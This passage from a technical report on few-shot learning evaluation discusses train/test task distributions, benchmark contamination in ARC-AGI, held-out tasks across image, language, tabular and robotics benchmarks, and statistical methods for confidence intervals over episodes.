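where T is the number of training tasks or of test tasks, whichever is smaller. With 100 classes and 600 five-way test tasks, this is below 10⁻¹².

A large pool could make the overlap small, but the training tasks would then contain far too many classes. A thousand 5-way tasks drawn from a pool of 5,000 classes would include about 3,160 different classes, rather than the benchmark's 64. So the hypothesis that tasks are drawn independently from one distribution fails for every pool size.

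The proof is sound, but it shows only that the tasks are not both independent and identically distributed. Setlur and colleagues drop the assumption of identical distribution. They treat the split as fixed, so training tasks are drawn uniformly from the numbered sets of five training classes, and test tasks uniformly from the numbered sets of five test classes. On this view, a test on new classes evaluates performance under a distribution shift.

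A random split can keep the second assumption, that tasks are identically distributed, while dropping the first, that they are independent. Suppose we randomly assign 64 of the 100 classes to training and 20 others to testing. Before the split is known, any particular five classes are as likely to make up a training episode as a test episode, so one episode of each kind has the same distribution. They are not independent, because a class in a training episode cannot appear in any test episode. Two independent draws of five classes from all 100 would share at least one class 23% of the time. Under this split, two training episodes do so 34% of the time and two test episodes 81% of the time, while a training and a test episode never do.

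Setlur and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They note that a random partition of classes is not a random partition of tasks, and that benchmarks draw and score tasks. This is true, but it is an argument against independence. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the other reading, writing that if the test classes are a random selection from a larger set, the expected score equals the accuracy over that set.

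The two readings support different claims about the same score. If the split is fixed, test episodes are independent draws, and thousands of them can be used to estimate accuracy on tasks from those 20 classes very precisely, but the result applies only to those classes. A guarantee that assumes training and test tasks come from the same distribution does not apply to it.

If the held-out classes are chosen at random, the score is an unbiased estimate of performance on new classes from the same source, which is probably what most readers want to know. But the score is based on only 20 classes, however many episodes are built from them, so an error bar computed over episodes is too narrow. Similarly, a bound that requires T independent training tasks can't use the number of training episodes as T, because those episodes all share the same 64 classes.

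The second reading also needs a large pool of classes. If the pool were only the 100 miniImageNet classes, a random 5-way task would avoid all 64 training classes just 0.5% of the time, so a test that always avoids them would be unrepresentative. Triantafillou and colleagues report that ImageNet as a whole has 82,115 concepts, and a random 5-way task from all of them would avoid the 64 about 99.6% of the time. The classes must also have been split at random. tieredImageNet, FC100 and the 2016 version of miniImageNet separate classes by kind, so only the first reading applies to them.

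### When the ranking of methods reverses

The distinction between the two kinds of test matters because the method that does best in one often does not do best in the other, as Setlur and colleagues found in experiments from 2021.

The comparison covered four meta-learners. Prototypical networks and a first-order version of MAML, which skips part of the gradient calculation, work much as described earlier. The other two use a network to turn images into lists of numbers, then fit a linear classifier to the support set, one by ridge regression and the other as a support vector machine (SVM).

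For same-distribution evaluation, they used the FEMNIST handwriting tasks (2,509 writers for training and 538 for testing) and the Zappos shoe tasks. In a Zappos task, the learner must recognise shoes that have two given attributes, such as a buckle and a high heel. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The Zappos tasks are 2-way 5-shot, and the miniImageNet tasks are 5-way 5-shot.

| Method | FEMNIST | Zappos, 1,000 training tasks | Zappos, 50 training tasks | miniImageNet, new classes |
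|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 94.72 | 86.58 | 77.67 | 76.22 |
| Ridge regression | 94.71 | 85.56 | 74.75 | 77.20 |
| SVM | 94.22 | 85.12 | 74.06 | 77.72 |
| First-order MAML | not run | 80.14 | 69.85 | 75.96 |

Prototypical networks beat the SVM by 3.6 points on Zappos with 50 training tasks and lose to it by 1.5 points on miniImageNet, with margins of error below 0.2 points in both cases. The handwriting result is weaker evidence because the top three methods are within half a point of one another and the margins of error are about 0.4 points.

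However, the comparison between shoes and miniImageNet does not show that the shift causes the reversal. When Setlur and colleagues tested the shoe models on pairs from 30 other attributes, which is a shifted evaluation, prototypical networks still came first and the SVM third (74.67% against 72.84% in the 5-shot version). Another difference between the datasets, such as the number of classes per task (two for shoes, five for miniImageNet), could explain the reversal.

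A better-controlled experiment keeps the dataset and the trained models the same. Setlur and colleagues found about 700 ImageNet photographs that miniImageNet does not use for each of its training classes. They built fresh episodes from these to test the same models on the training distribution as well as on new classes. For CIFAR-FS, FC100 and tieredImageNet, which had no spare photographs, they set aside about a fifth of each training class before training. On all four benchmarks, the ranking of methods on fresh episodes of training classes matched their ranking on shoes, but often differed from their ranking on new classes. Two methods based on ordinary classification training beat every meta-learner on new classes, but did not beat the best meta-learner on fresh episodes of training classes.

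Another test used episodes that mixed training and test classes. On miniImageNet, the methods mostly kept their same-distribution ranking when each class had at most a 20% chance of coming from the test group. At higher probabilities, the ranking changed.

Some training choices also raise accuracy on one test while lowering it on the other. Using the same support photographs for a class throughout training raised accuracy on new classes but lowered it on fresh episodes of training classes. Higher learning rates for first-order MAML on FC100 had the opposite effect.

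A test on new photographs of the training classes still contains new tasks in the sense of the population loss. Setlur and colleagues put the number of miniImageNet training episodes at around a million, which could cover at most 13% of the 7.6 million possible sets of five training classes. However, only the combinations of classes are new. This test suits someone who wants to check the theory's predictions or who will meet the same classes in other groupings, but a user with photographs of a new disease needs a test on classes held out from training.

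### The cost of choosing a model on validation classes

Training produces a series of saved models, or snapshots, and researchers usually choose the one with the highest accuracy on the validation classes. If the validation classes differ from the test classes in important ways, that snapshot may be a poor choice.

In one miniImageNet run, Setlur and colleagues saw validation accuracy hold steady or rise throughout, while accuracy on the test classes began to fall after the 30th round of training. On FC100, the snapshot chosen by validation was less accurate on the test classes than the best snapshot, by 0.7 points for prototypical networks, 0.9 for first-order MAML, 1.1 for the SVM and 1.2 for ridge regression. Gaps of this size can affect the methods' ranking, because their best results often differed by less than 1.5 points.

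Part of that loss is unavoidable, since nobody can tell which snapshot does best on the test tasks without looking at the test results. Setlur and colleagues therefore also measured how closely the validation and test rankings of snapshots agreed. Agreement was consistently better for the shoe tasks, where both sets of tasks have the same distribution, and only weak on CIFAR-FS and FC100.

Selecting models on fresh episodes of training classes is no safer than selecting them on validation classes. It gave prototypical networks 80.45% accuracy on tieredImageNet, against 80.05% with validation classes, but it gave the SVM 80.49% on CIFAR-FS, against 82.65%. Most of these benchmarks have only 20 test classes, so the ranking can also depend on which classes happen to be in the test set.

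### Benchmarks in 2026

The models in those experiments learned only from the benchmark's training classes. Many current systems start from a network pretrained on millions of images, but class-disjoint splits remain common.

Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, tested the older kind of system on eight datasets, including miniImageNet, Omniglot, music notation and medical scans. Compared with no earlier training, training first on other classes of the same dataset raised accuracy by 33.4 points on average, and training first on a different dataset raised it by 23.8. They regard the difference of almost 10 points as an optimistic bias in the usual splits, because people with few labelled examples seldom have thousands more from similar classes.

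The bias is much smaller for natural photographs, at 2.0 points on miniImageNet. It also depends on which other dataset is used for training. In 20-way 5-shot tasks on Omniglot, training on other Omniglot characters scored 61.7%, while training on different datasets scored from 45.5% to 72.6%, so at least one of them was better than Omniglot itself. All images were 40 by 40 pixels, so these scores are not comparable with those in other papers. A class-disjoint split also matches some real situations, such as a museum that has labelled 300 species of beetle and then finds another.

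Researchers often use a "base-to-novel" test for models such as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to match pictures with text. They adapt the model to examples of some classes in a dataset, the base classes, then test whether it can recognise the remaining classes from their names alone. *PERL* (2026) and *ToolFG* (2026) divide each dataset's classes in half. *PERL* also adapts a model to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and tests it on other datasets without further training. This resembles Meta-Dataset's test on its two reserved datasets, except that *PERL* gives the model no support set.

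The base-to-novel test measures whether adapting a model to one set of classes harms its performance on another. Here too, the new classes come without labelled examples, so the test does not measure few-shot learning as defined in this report. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such harm on its benchmark, FewTrans, which covers ten datasets and puts about four fifths of the classes in the base group. Every tested method designed for adapting CLIP improved its accuracy on base classes but left it less accurate on novel classes than the unadapted model.

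"Novel" here means absent from the adaptation step. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, which probably included most of the classes. The results of Luo and colleagues are consistent with this. After fine-tuning on a few examples, CLIP did better than the other models on sketches, textures and aircraft. But on fungi, whose names are mostly rare words, it reached 54.8%, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on images without text.

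Luo and colleagues also object to choosing settings on a large labelled validation set, which a user with five photographs does not have. Settings matter a lot in such small tasks. Across ten 1-shot tasks from one collection of satellite images, the best learning rate for the main network varied by a factor of 25. They propose running a method with a range of settings and averaging the outputs. On the satellite images, this gave 70.7%, close to the best individual setting's 71.0% and far above the average setting's 60.0%. On aircraft, the combined prediction beat every individual setting (63.3% against at most 61.9%), so the score no longer describes any one model a user might run.

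Other tests hold out images but not classes. A common set of 11 datasets for few-shot CLIP methods has no separate test images for ImageNet, so researchers usually report results on ImageNet's official validation images. *LE-GDA* (2026) notes that the published code for an earlier method, GDA-CLIP, chose one of its settings on the same 50,000 images that it used for the final score. *LE-GDA* instead uses 10 of the 50 images in each class to choose settings and the other 40 for evaluation.

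## Held-out tasks for language models, tabular models and robots

A program can assemble image tasks from a list of classes, but translation, question answering and robot arm control have no such list, so researchers in these fields had to hold out something else.

### Holding out a type of language task

In language research, a task is usually a whole dataset with thousands of examples of one job, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Testing a model on datasets it wasn't trained on may not test it on new tasks, because many datasets pose the same problem. In natural language inference, for example, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, as "someone is making music" follows from "a man is playing the guitar". SNLI and RTE are two of many datasets of this kind. A model trained on SNLI will find new sentences in RTE, but it has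 already practised the rule that connects sentences to labels, so the test is closer to new examples of a training task than to a new task.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, held out whole types of task. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, wrote instructions for each dataset, and fine-tuned a language model, which they called FLAN, on them. They counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had not trained on anything from any cluster it belonged to, so they needed a separate model for each cluster they tested. They also dropped clusters from training if they were too similar to the one being tested. When testing inference, for example, they left out paraphrase datasets, because two sentences with the same meaning also imply each other. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples in the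 prompt.

Task types still overlap, because one dataset can train more than one skill. Wei and colleagues wrote ten instruction templates per dataset, and up to three of them reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, collected 1,616 tasks in 76 categories from 88 contributors. They chose 12 categories by hand for testing, which contain 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. They also removed every training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, because a dataset of questions and answers can supply both a task of answering the questions and a task of writing them. A model trained to write the questions would already have seen the answers. Of the 1,462 tasks outside the test categories, 1,271 remained for training in the multilingual test. The English test had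 757 training tasks.

Their 11-billion-parameter model beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on the 119 English test tasks, scored by overlap with the correct text. The comparison somewhat favours their model, because it had trained on hundreds of tasks with instructions in the same layout. No one outside OpenAI could check which of the test tasks were new to InstructGPT, because its training prompts were not public.

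*CrossFit* (Ye, Lin and Ren, 2021) tests how much holding out a task type changes the result by splitting one collection of tasks in eight ways. The collection has 160 tasks, although Wang and colleagues list it as having 269. A model first trains on the training tasks, then fine-tunes on a few examples of each test task, typically 16 per class. The score is the average relative gain over fine-tuning on those few examples alone.

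With a random split into 120 training, 20 validation and 20 test tasks, the gain was 35.1%. It was 16.9% when the eight inference tasks were held out and the training set was 57 other classification tasks. The two splits have different test tasks, and some tasks leave more room for improvement, so the difference may not be due to leakage in the random split. Holding out nine reading-comprehension tasks gave a gain of 32.8%, almost as large as with the random split.

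Three of the splits do share the same ten test tasks, all classification. The gain was 11.7% after training on 45 classification tasks, 11.9% after 45 tasks of other kinds and 11.8% after a mixture. So for this fairly small model, training on tasks from the same broad category gave no advantage. Any leakage must come from closer similarities, such as those between two inference datasets, and these three splits don't isolate them.

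Scores on held-out task types also depend on a small number of independent choices. Wang and colleagues test on 15,310 examples from 154 tasks, but these tasks come from only 12 categories, which they selected for variety. Ye and colleagues drew five different small training sets from each dataset, which gave 800 few-shot tasks, but they are careful to describe the collection as having 160 tasks.

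### When nobody can search the training text

As with CLIP's "novel" classes, "unseen" in all three collections means only that a task was absent from fine-tuning. The model behind FLAN had already been pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, about a tenth of them not in English. Even when translation was the held-out cluster, the pretraining data very probably included French, German and Romanian.

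*Contamination* is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Any dataset that has been on the web for years may be in the training text of a current commercial model.

A developer can search its training text for long word sequences that also appear in the test. This finds copies but misses paraphrases, translations and the same puzzle in another notation. Outsiders without access to the training text can give the model the first half of a test item and check whether it produces the second half word for word. A model that does so has almost certainly seen the item, but failure is only weak evidence that it has not, since a model can benefit from text it cannot reproduce.

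Both checks also miss training on new tasks that someone has written, or generated by the million, to resemble the test. The model is then trained on exactly the kind of problem it will face, even if no sentence of the test appears in the training data. Whether that should count as contamination depends on what the test is for. The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-documented case.

### Secret puzzles

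François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle is therefore a few-shot task, with the pairs as the support set and the new grid as the query.

The first version of ARC-AGI has 1,000 puzzles: 400 easy public ones for training, 400 harder public ones for developers' own tests, 100 semi-private and 100 private (technical report *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). The semi-private puzzles are unpublished, but the organisers send them to companies' servers to test commercial models, so they could leak. The private puzzles are for systems that run offline. The second version, from 2025, has 120 puzzles in its public evaluation set (Land, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*,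 2026) and 240 in total in its two hidden sets (Case and Danger, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). The organisers kept an evaluation puzzle only if at least two people had solved it (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025).

In May 2025, the best score on the semi-private set was 3.0%. Land's system reached 72.9% by February 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a system by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the private set and three other teams passed 85%.

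These systems can't have memorised puzzles that the organisers kept private, but they may have trained on similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could exploit this by having a model write new ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the training puzzles cover the space so densely that any hidden puzzle from the same distribution is close to one of them. The Foundation believes that this has happened, deliberately or not, with both early versions of ARC-AGI.

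The Foundation's published evidence is an excerpt from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the Foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code. This is good evidence that ARC data was well represented in training. It does not show that hidden puzzles leaked, or even that anyone generated puzzles in bulk, because the public puzzles and the many web pages about them use the same code.

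Another check for contamination is to compare scores on public and hidden puzzles. Land's system scored 76.1% on the public set, 3.2 points more than on the semi-private one. With 120 puzzles and a score near 75%, the standard error is about 4 points, so a gap this small is not evidence of contamination. It is also only weak evidence against contamination, and the comparison cannot detect training on similar puzzles, which would raise both scores.

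Under Baxter's model, the dense training that the Foundation calls a "shortcut" is just learning from many tasks drawn from Q. A learner that trains on a million puzzles and then solves new ones from the same source has a low population loss, and the private set measures that correctly. But the Foundation wants to know whether a system can handle a kind of problem nobody prepared it for, and a private set with the same distribution as the public one is a poor test of that.

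### Games unlike the public examples

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. It has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. By design, the semi-private and private games follow a different distribution from the public ones, as they are harder and have different mechanics.

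The designers also tried to keep the games different by checking whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This is a rare attempt to measure how distinct tasks are, but it is lenient. Half of the combined length is the average length of one solution, so the rule flags only pairs for which solving one game nearly solves the other, and two games that share a third of their logic would pass.

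Each level's score depends on how many moves the system needs compared with a typical successful human. If the human needs h moves and the system needs a, the score is (h/a)², up to a cap, so a system that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%. Later levels count for more.

At ARC-AGI-3's release, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that this newer model scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software, which carries forward notes the model selects, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard software and 100% with the other, while Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard software with 81.2%. OpenAI had already found that two such settings tripled an earlier model's score (*How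 enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

The surrounding software is part of the learner A, so the two setups test different learners, and neither score is the "true" one. Preserving a model's reasoning adds no information about a particular game, but other software does. The Foundation hired researchers to build support software around three public games, then tried it on the rest of the public set. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The information about the test family came through the people who wrote the software, so searching the training text would not find it.

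For this reason, the Foundation's official leaderboard never includes scores on the public games, and it excludes software written for ARC. But the Foundation can't see how a company trained its model, and since March anyone has been able to study the 25 public games and generate similar ones. The rise from 0.5% to 81.2% still shows that models now adapt to hidden games they have never played. It is less clear how much of that gain would carry over to a different format.

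Another form of selection can inflate contest scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 for an offline system that learns each game only through its prompt and the files it writes, without changing its weights. This is the highest score from several submissions to a leaderboard that contestants could see, so it probably slightly overestimates performance on new games. A separate private set avoids this bias if nobody uses it to choose between submissions.

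### Tabular models, whose training distribution is known

Some models for tables, such as hospital records or sales figures, are trained on synthetic tables. The best known is TabPFN, an in-context learner that takes the labelled rows of a table as its support set and predicts the labels of the other rows.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) sets out the training loop:

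1. A program draws a complete artificial dataset from a distribution over ways of generating data.
2. It splits the dataset into a support set and query rows.
3. It adjusts the network so that the network predicts the query labels better, given the support set.

The generator relies largely on *structural causal models*, systems of equations in which some columns help determine others. To make one table, the program can draw a random diagram of causes and effects, choose random equations for it, generate the rows and make one column the label. *TabPFN* (2025) reports that the version it examines, a network of about 7 million parameters, was trained on about 130 million datasets.

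The objective is the population loss itself, with the generator as Q. *TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a pretraining loss of this form for a related model.

This is the only kind of training described in this section in which the tasks are independent draws from a known distribution. That distribution, Q, is a computer program that its developers can inspect, and they can generate enough new tables to measure the loss as precisely as they like. If each table is used only once, the loss on it before the network's weights are updated is already an unbiased estimate of the population loss at that point in training.

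However, Q did not generate the real tables that users bring. Li and colleagues test on six suites of real classification datasets and five of regression datasets, and report the lowest average rank for their model on all eleven. This is good evidence that training on artificial tables transfers to real ones, at least relative to competing models. But a rank does not measure the size of the error, and a guarantee about new artificial tables would not cover these suites.

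A tabular model trained only on artificial tables cannot have seen the test tables, but some tabular models train on real data, and for them contamination remains a concern. Even with artificial tables, the test can influence Q through the choices its designers make. In *TAFFY*, for example, half of the training tasks mix rows from up to four variants of one causal process, and the network isn't told which variant each row came from. There are many such design choices, and a developer who keeps whichever options score best on the test suites of real tables has used those suites as validation tasks.

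### New goals and new skills for a robot arm

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a door, opening a drawer or picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta-World's tests of learning from a few attempts.

The easier test, ML1, uses one skill. The robot might learn to place an object at various positions and then be tested on a new one. The program hides the goal, so the robot has to find it by trial and error. The harder tests, ML10 and ML45, hold out whole skills. ML10 has 10 training skills and ML45 has 45, and both test on five others. A robot that has practised pushing and grasping may have to combine them in a movement it has never made.

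This difference resembles the one between new weights and a new kind of function in the linear prompts. New goal positions change a few numbers within a family of tasks the robot has trained on, so a program can generate any number of them, whereas someone has to design each new skill. McLean and colleagues report that current methods struggle less with ML1 than with ML10 and ML45, where success is still modest. They suggest that future benchmarks should fill the gap between ML1 and the other two.

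In their own experiments, the robot adapts over ten attempts at a test task, then has three scored attempts at each goal position. That makes 750 scored attempts across five skills with 50 positions each.

The benchmark's maintainers also replaced its original reward formulas without notice. For picking and placing, the old reward rose to about 1,200 on success, while the new one stops at 10. The task names stayed the same, so papers compared results from different versions. One paper reported 88.7% for a method called MOORE on ten tasks and 71.8% for an older method, SM. MOORE's apparent lead vanished when McLean and colleagues ran both with the new rewards, with MOORE getting 83.2% and SM 84.9%. With the old rewards, they got 71.4% for SM, close to its published figure.

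Those figures come from tests on the training tasks. On held-out tasks, the change of rewards made no significant difference to MAML. But RL², whose network adapts using the full history of actions and rewards, did much worse with the old rewards, probably because the raw reward values were among its inputs. Formally, the reward is part of the task, so by changing the rewards the maintainers had replaced all 50 tasks while keeping their names. *Meta-World+* includes both versions and requires the user to choose one.

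### The held-out units compared

The last column of the table gives the number of separate units behind each score. This is an upper limit on the number of independent units, because two puzzles or two skills may have a lot in common.

| Test | Unit held out | Who chose it | At random? | Independent units, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, usual version | image class | Ravi and Larochelle | yes | 20 |
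| FLAN | cluster of datasets | Wei and colleagues | no, one cluster at a time | 10 clusters tested |
| CrossFit, random split | dataset | Ye and colleagues | yes, from 160 they had selected | 20 |
| CrossFit, inference split | type of task | Ye and colleagues | no | 1 type, with 8 datasets |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | category of tasks | Wang and colleagues | no | 12 categories, with 154 tasks |
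| ARC-AGI-2, both hidden sets | puzzle | ARC Prize Foundation | no, filtered by human tests | 240 |
| ARC-AGI-3, private set | game | ARC Prize Foundation | no, made unlike the public games | 55 |
| TabPFN and related models | real table | compilers of the benchmark suites | no | number of distinct tables in the suites |
| Meta-World ML1 | goal position | a program | yes | many positions, but 1 skill |
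| Meta-World ML10 and ML45 | skill | designers of Meta-World | fixed list | 5 in each |

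## Estimating the loss on held-out tasks from episodes

To estimate the loss on held-out tasks, researchers usually average the accuracies of a few hundred sampled episodes and report

$$\text{mean}\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt T},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the single-episode accuracies and T, in this section, counts test episodes. The average of many independent scores follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and 95% of such a distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

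This method is still in use. El Baz and colleagues applied it to 600 episodes per entry in their MetaDL contest. *Few-Shot Learning Pipeline for Monkeypox Skin Disease Classification Using CNN Feature Extractors* (2026) applies it to 100 episodes and corrects for the small sample by taking the multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which raises it from 1.96 to 1.98.

The formula also sets a maximum margin, which helps in checking published figures. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most one half, and with 600 episodes the margin cannot exceed 4.0 percentage points. The MetaDL results list one prize-winning entry at 28.9% plus or minus 6.3, which is impossible. The margin was presumably 0.63, the figure listed for the same team in the previous round.

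### A guarantee for a fixed learner

The usual interval is an approximation that improves as T grows. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of episodes, provided that each episode's loss lies between 0 and 1. If L̂_test is the average loss over T independent held-out episodes, then

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat L_{\text{test}}-L(A)|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

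$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

With 600 episodes and δ = 0.05, the margin of error is √(ln 40 / 1,200) ≈ 0.055. If the average accuracy is 50%, the true value is therefore between about 44.5% and 55.5%, with 95% confidence. A margin of one percentage point would require about 18,400 episodes.

This is seven times as wide as the 0.78 points that Snell and colleagues reported for the same number of episodes. Their interval uses the measured spread of the scores, about 10 points, whereas Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every episode scores either 0 or 1.

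The inequality holds however A was trained, provided A is fixed before anyone looks at the test episodes. If a researcher scores 50 snapshots on these episodes and keeps the best, that snapshot's score is too high on average and the inequality no longer applies to it. The MetaDL organisers instead ran each final entry three times and kept the lowest score, which protects against lucky runs but makes the published figure slightly too low on average.

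The episodes must also be independent draws from Q, so a guarantee based on a fixed set of 20 test classes covers only tasks built from those classes and their photographs.

### More queries or more tasks

Episode scores vary with the choice of task and support set and with the choice of queries. If each episode has b queries, independent once the task and support set are known, the variance of the average score is

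$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\sigma_{\text{between}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{b}\right).$$

The first term is the variance of the true accuracy from one episode to the next, and the second comes from the variance of individual answers. The 2017 result for prototypical networks, with 75 queries per episode, implies standard deviations of about 7.9 points between episodes and 49.4 points for a single answer. The table applies these two figures to other designs.

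| Episodes | Queries per episode | Total queries | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75 | 45,000 | 0.78 |
| 600 | 750 | 450,000 | 0.65 |
| 600 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.63 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 450,000 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 750 | 45,000 | 2.05 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 45,000 | 0.54 |

Increasing the number of queries tenfold reduces the margin by a sixth, compared with two thirds for the same increase in episodes. Even with unlimited queries, the margin would still be 0.63 points.

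The variance splits the same way in language model evaluations, with questions in place of tasks and repeated answers in place of queries. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a model whose chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question twice removes a third of the variance in the average score and asking four times removes half, but no number of repeats removes more than two thirds.

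Some researchers instead run a model several times on the same questions and report how much its total score varies. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this omits the variation between questions. A model that always repeats its answers would get an error bar of zero, even on a test of ten questions.

Many short episodes are the best design only if episodes are cheap. When a learner fine-tunes a large model for every task, adapting to the support set costs far more than labelling another query. If a task costs as much as c queries, the narrowest interval for a given budget comes from

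$$b=\frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}}{\sigma_{\text{between}}}\sqrt{c}.$$

With the figures above and c = 100, that is about 62 queries per episode.

Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) used simulations to choose the number of episodes and test examples for *FLEX*, a benchmark for few-shot language tasks. Their model took about 95 seconds of computing time to adapt to each episode. They varied the computing budget and the true accuracy, and counted how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy. Keeping that share within one percentage point of 95% took more than 60 episodes at every budget, whereas several earlier evaluations had used one, five or ten. They chose 90 episodes with about 470 test examples each.

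### Episodes that reuse the same photographs

Evaluation code usually draws every episode from the full set of test photographs, so the same photograph can appear in many episodes. DTD, a collection of texture photographs in Meta-Dataset, has 840 photographs in its test split. A 5-way 5-shot episode with 15 queries per class uses 100 of them, so 600 episodes use each photograph about 71 times on average.

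Lafargue and colleagues argue that readers misinterpret the resulting intervals. Such an interval describes how much the average would change with new episodes drawn from the same photographs, not the result to expect with new photographs, which is usually what people want to know. With 20,000 episodes, the interval for DTD would shrink to less than a tenth of a point either way, even though the episodes would still come from the same 840 photographs.

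Lafargue and colleagues call this a closed interval. For what they call an open interval, their program uses each photograph only once:

1. It picks five classes at random from those that still have enough unused photographs.
2. It draws a support set and a query set from these classes and removes those photographs from the pool.
3. It repeats this until fewer than five classes have enough photographs left.
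4. It averages the scores and computes the margin with Student's t-distribution, since there may be only a few episodes.

They compared the two kinds of interval on nine Meta-Dataset collections. The table gives one learner's percentage accuracy. This learner fits a logistic regression to features from CLIP, the image-text model.

| Collection | Test images | 600 episodes, images reused | Each image used once |
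|---|---|---|---|
| DTD textures | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | 70.86 ± 0.88 | 74.78 ± 1.89 |
| Traffic signs | 39,252 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| Quickdraw sketches | 7,710,295 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

On DTD, the open interval is almost nine times as wide as the closed one, since 840 photographs provide at most eight episodes without reuse. On Quickdraw, the open interval is narrower. Six hundred episodes use at most 60,000 of the 7.7 million sketches, so the closed interval involves hardly any reuse and is close to an open interval based on 600 episodes. But sampling without reuse is not limited to 600 episodes, and running more makes the open interval narrower. Its width of 0.36 implies about 2,000 episodes, so Lafargue and colleagues must have stopped long before the sketches ran out.

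Averaged over all the results they tabulate, open intervals are about four times as wide as closed ones. (One sentence in their paper has this backwards, saying that closed intervals are on average 3.8 times larger.)

A weakness of the open intervals is that they allow for new photographs but not for new classes. DTD has 120 photographs per class and only seven classes in its test split, so eight 5-way episodes must use most of those classes repeatedly, yet Lafargue and colleagues treat the classes as fresh random draws.

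Second, the two programs do not always estimate the same quantity. On traffic signs, the same learner gets 82.99% with reuse and 77.02% without, and the intervals are far apart. This is probably because some signs have many more photographs than others. Without reuse, the photographs of rare signs run out and all remaining episodes consist of common signs, so the second program averages over a different mix of tasks.

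When photographs are limited, large query sets are wasteful because each extra query leaves fewer photographs for other episodes. Lafargue and colleagues found that the narrowest open intervals came from about one query per class in 1-shot tasks, five in 5-shot tasks and seven in 10-shot tasks, instead of the customary 15. In their analysis, the best number of queries depends on the number of shots but not on the size of the dataset.

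### Comparing two methods on the same episodes

Most papers want to know which of two methods is better, and this takes less data than measuring either accuracy precisely. Five similar dog breeds are hard for almost any method. If both methods face the same episodes, an unlucky run of hard ones lowers both scores and largely cancels out in the difference. A paired test uses this by computing the difference in each episode and forming an interval for the average difference. For scores X and Y on the same episode,

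$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Lafargue and colleagues plotted two methods' scores on the same traffic-sign episodes and found a correlation of 0.675. If the two scores have equal variance, testing both methods on the same episodes instead of separate ones cuts the variance of the difference by 67.5%, about as much as tripling the number of episodes would.

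They compared six combinations of a pretrained network and an adaptation method on nine collections, which makes 135 comparisons. The number with a clear winner rose from 57 with open intervals and no pairing to 94 with pairing. Part of this gain comes from the strictness of their unpaired rule, which declared a winner only if the two intervals did not overlap. This is stricter than a 5% test because two equally wide 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006.

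The usual closed intervals had given a clear winner in 114 comparisons. In 27 of these, the difference stopped being significant with open intervals but became significant again with a paired test. In 12, the paired test did not confirm the winner. In the paired tests, fine-tuning the whole network on each task, the most compute-intensive method, beat a method that needed less compute on the same network in 4 of 36 comparisons and lost in 14.

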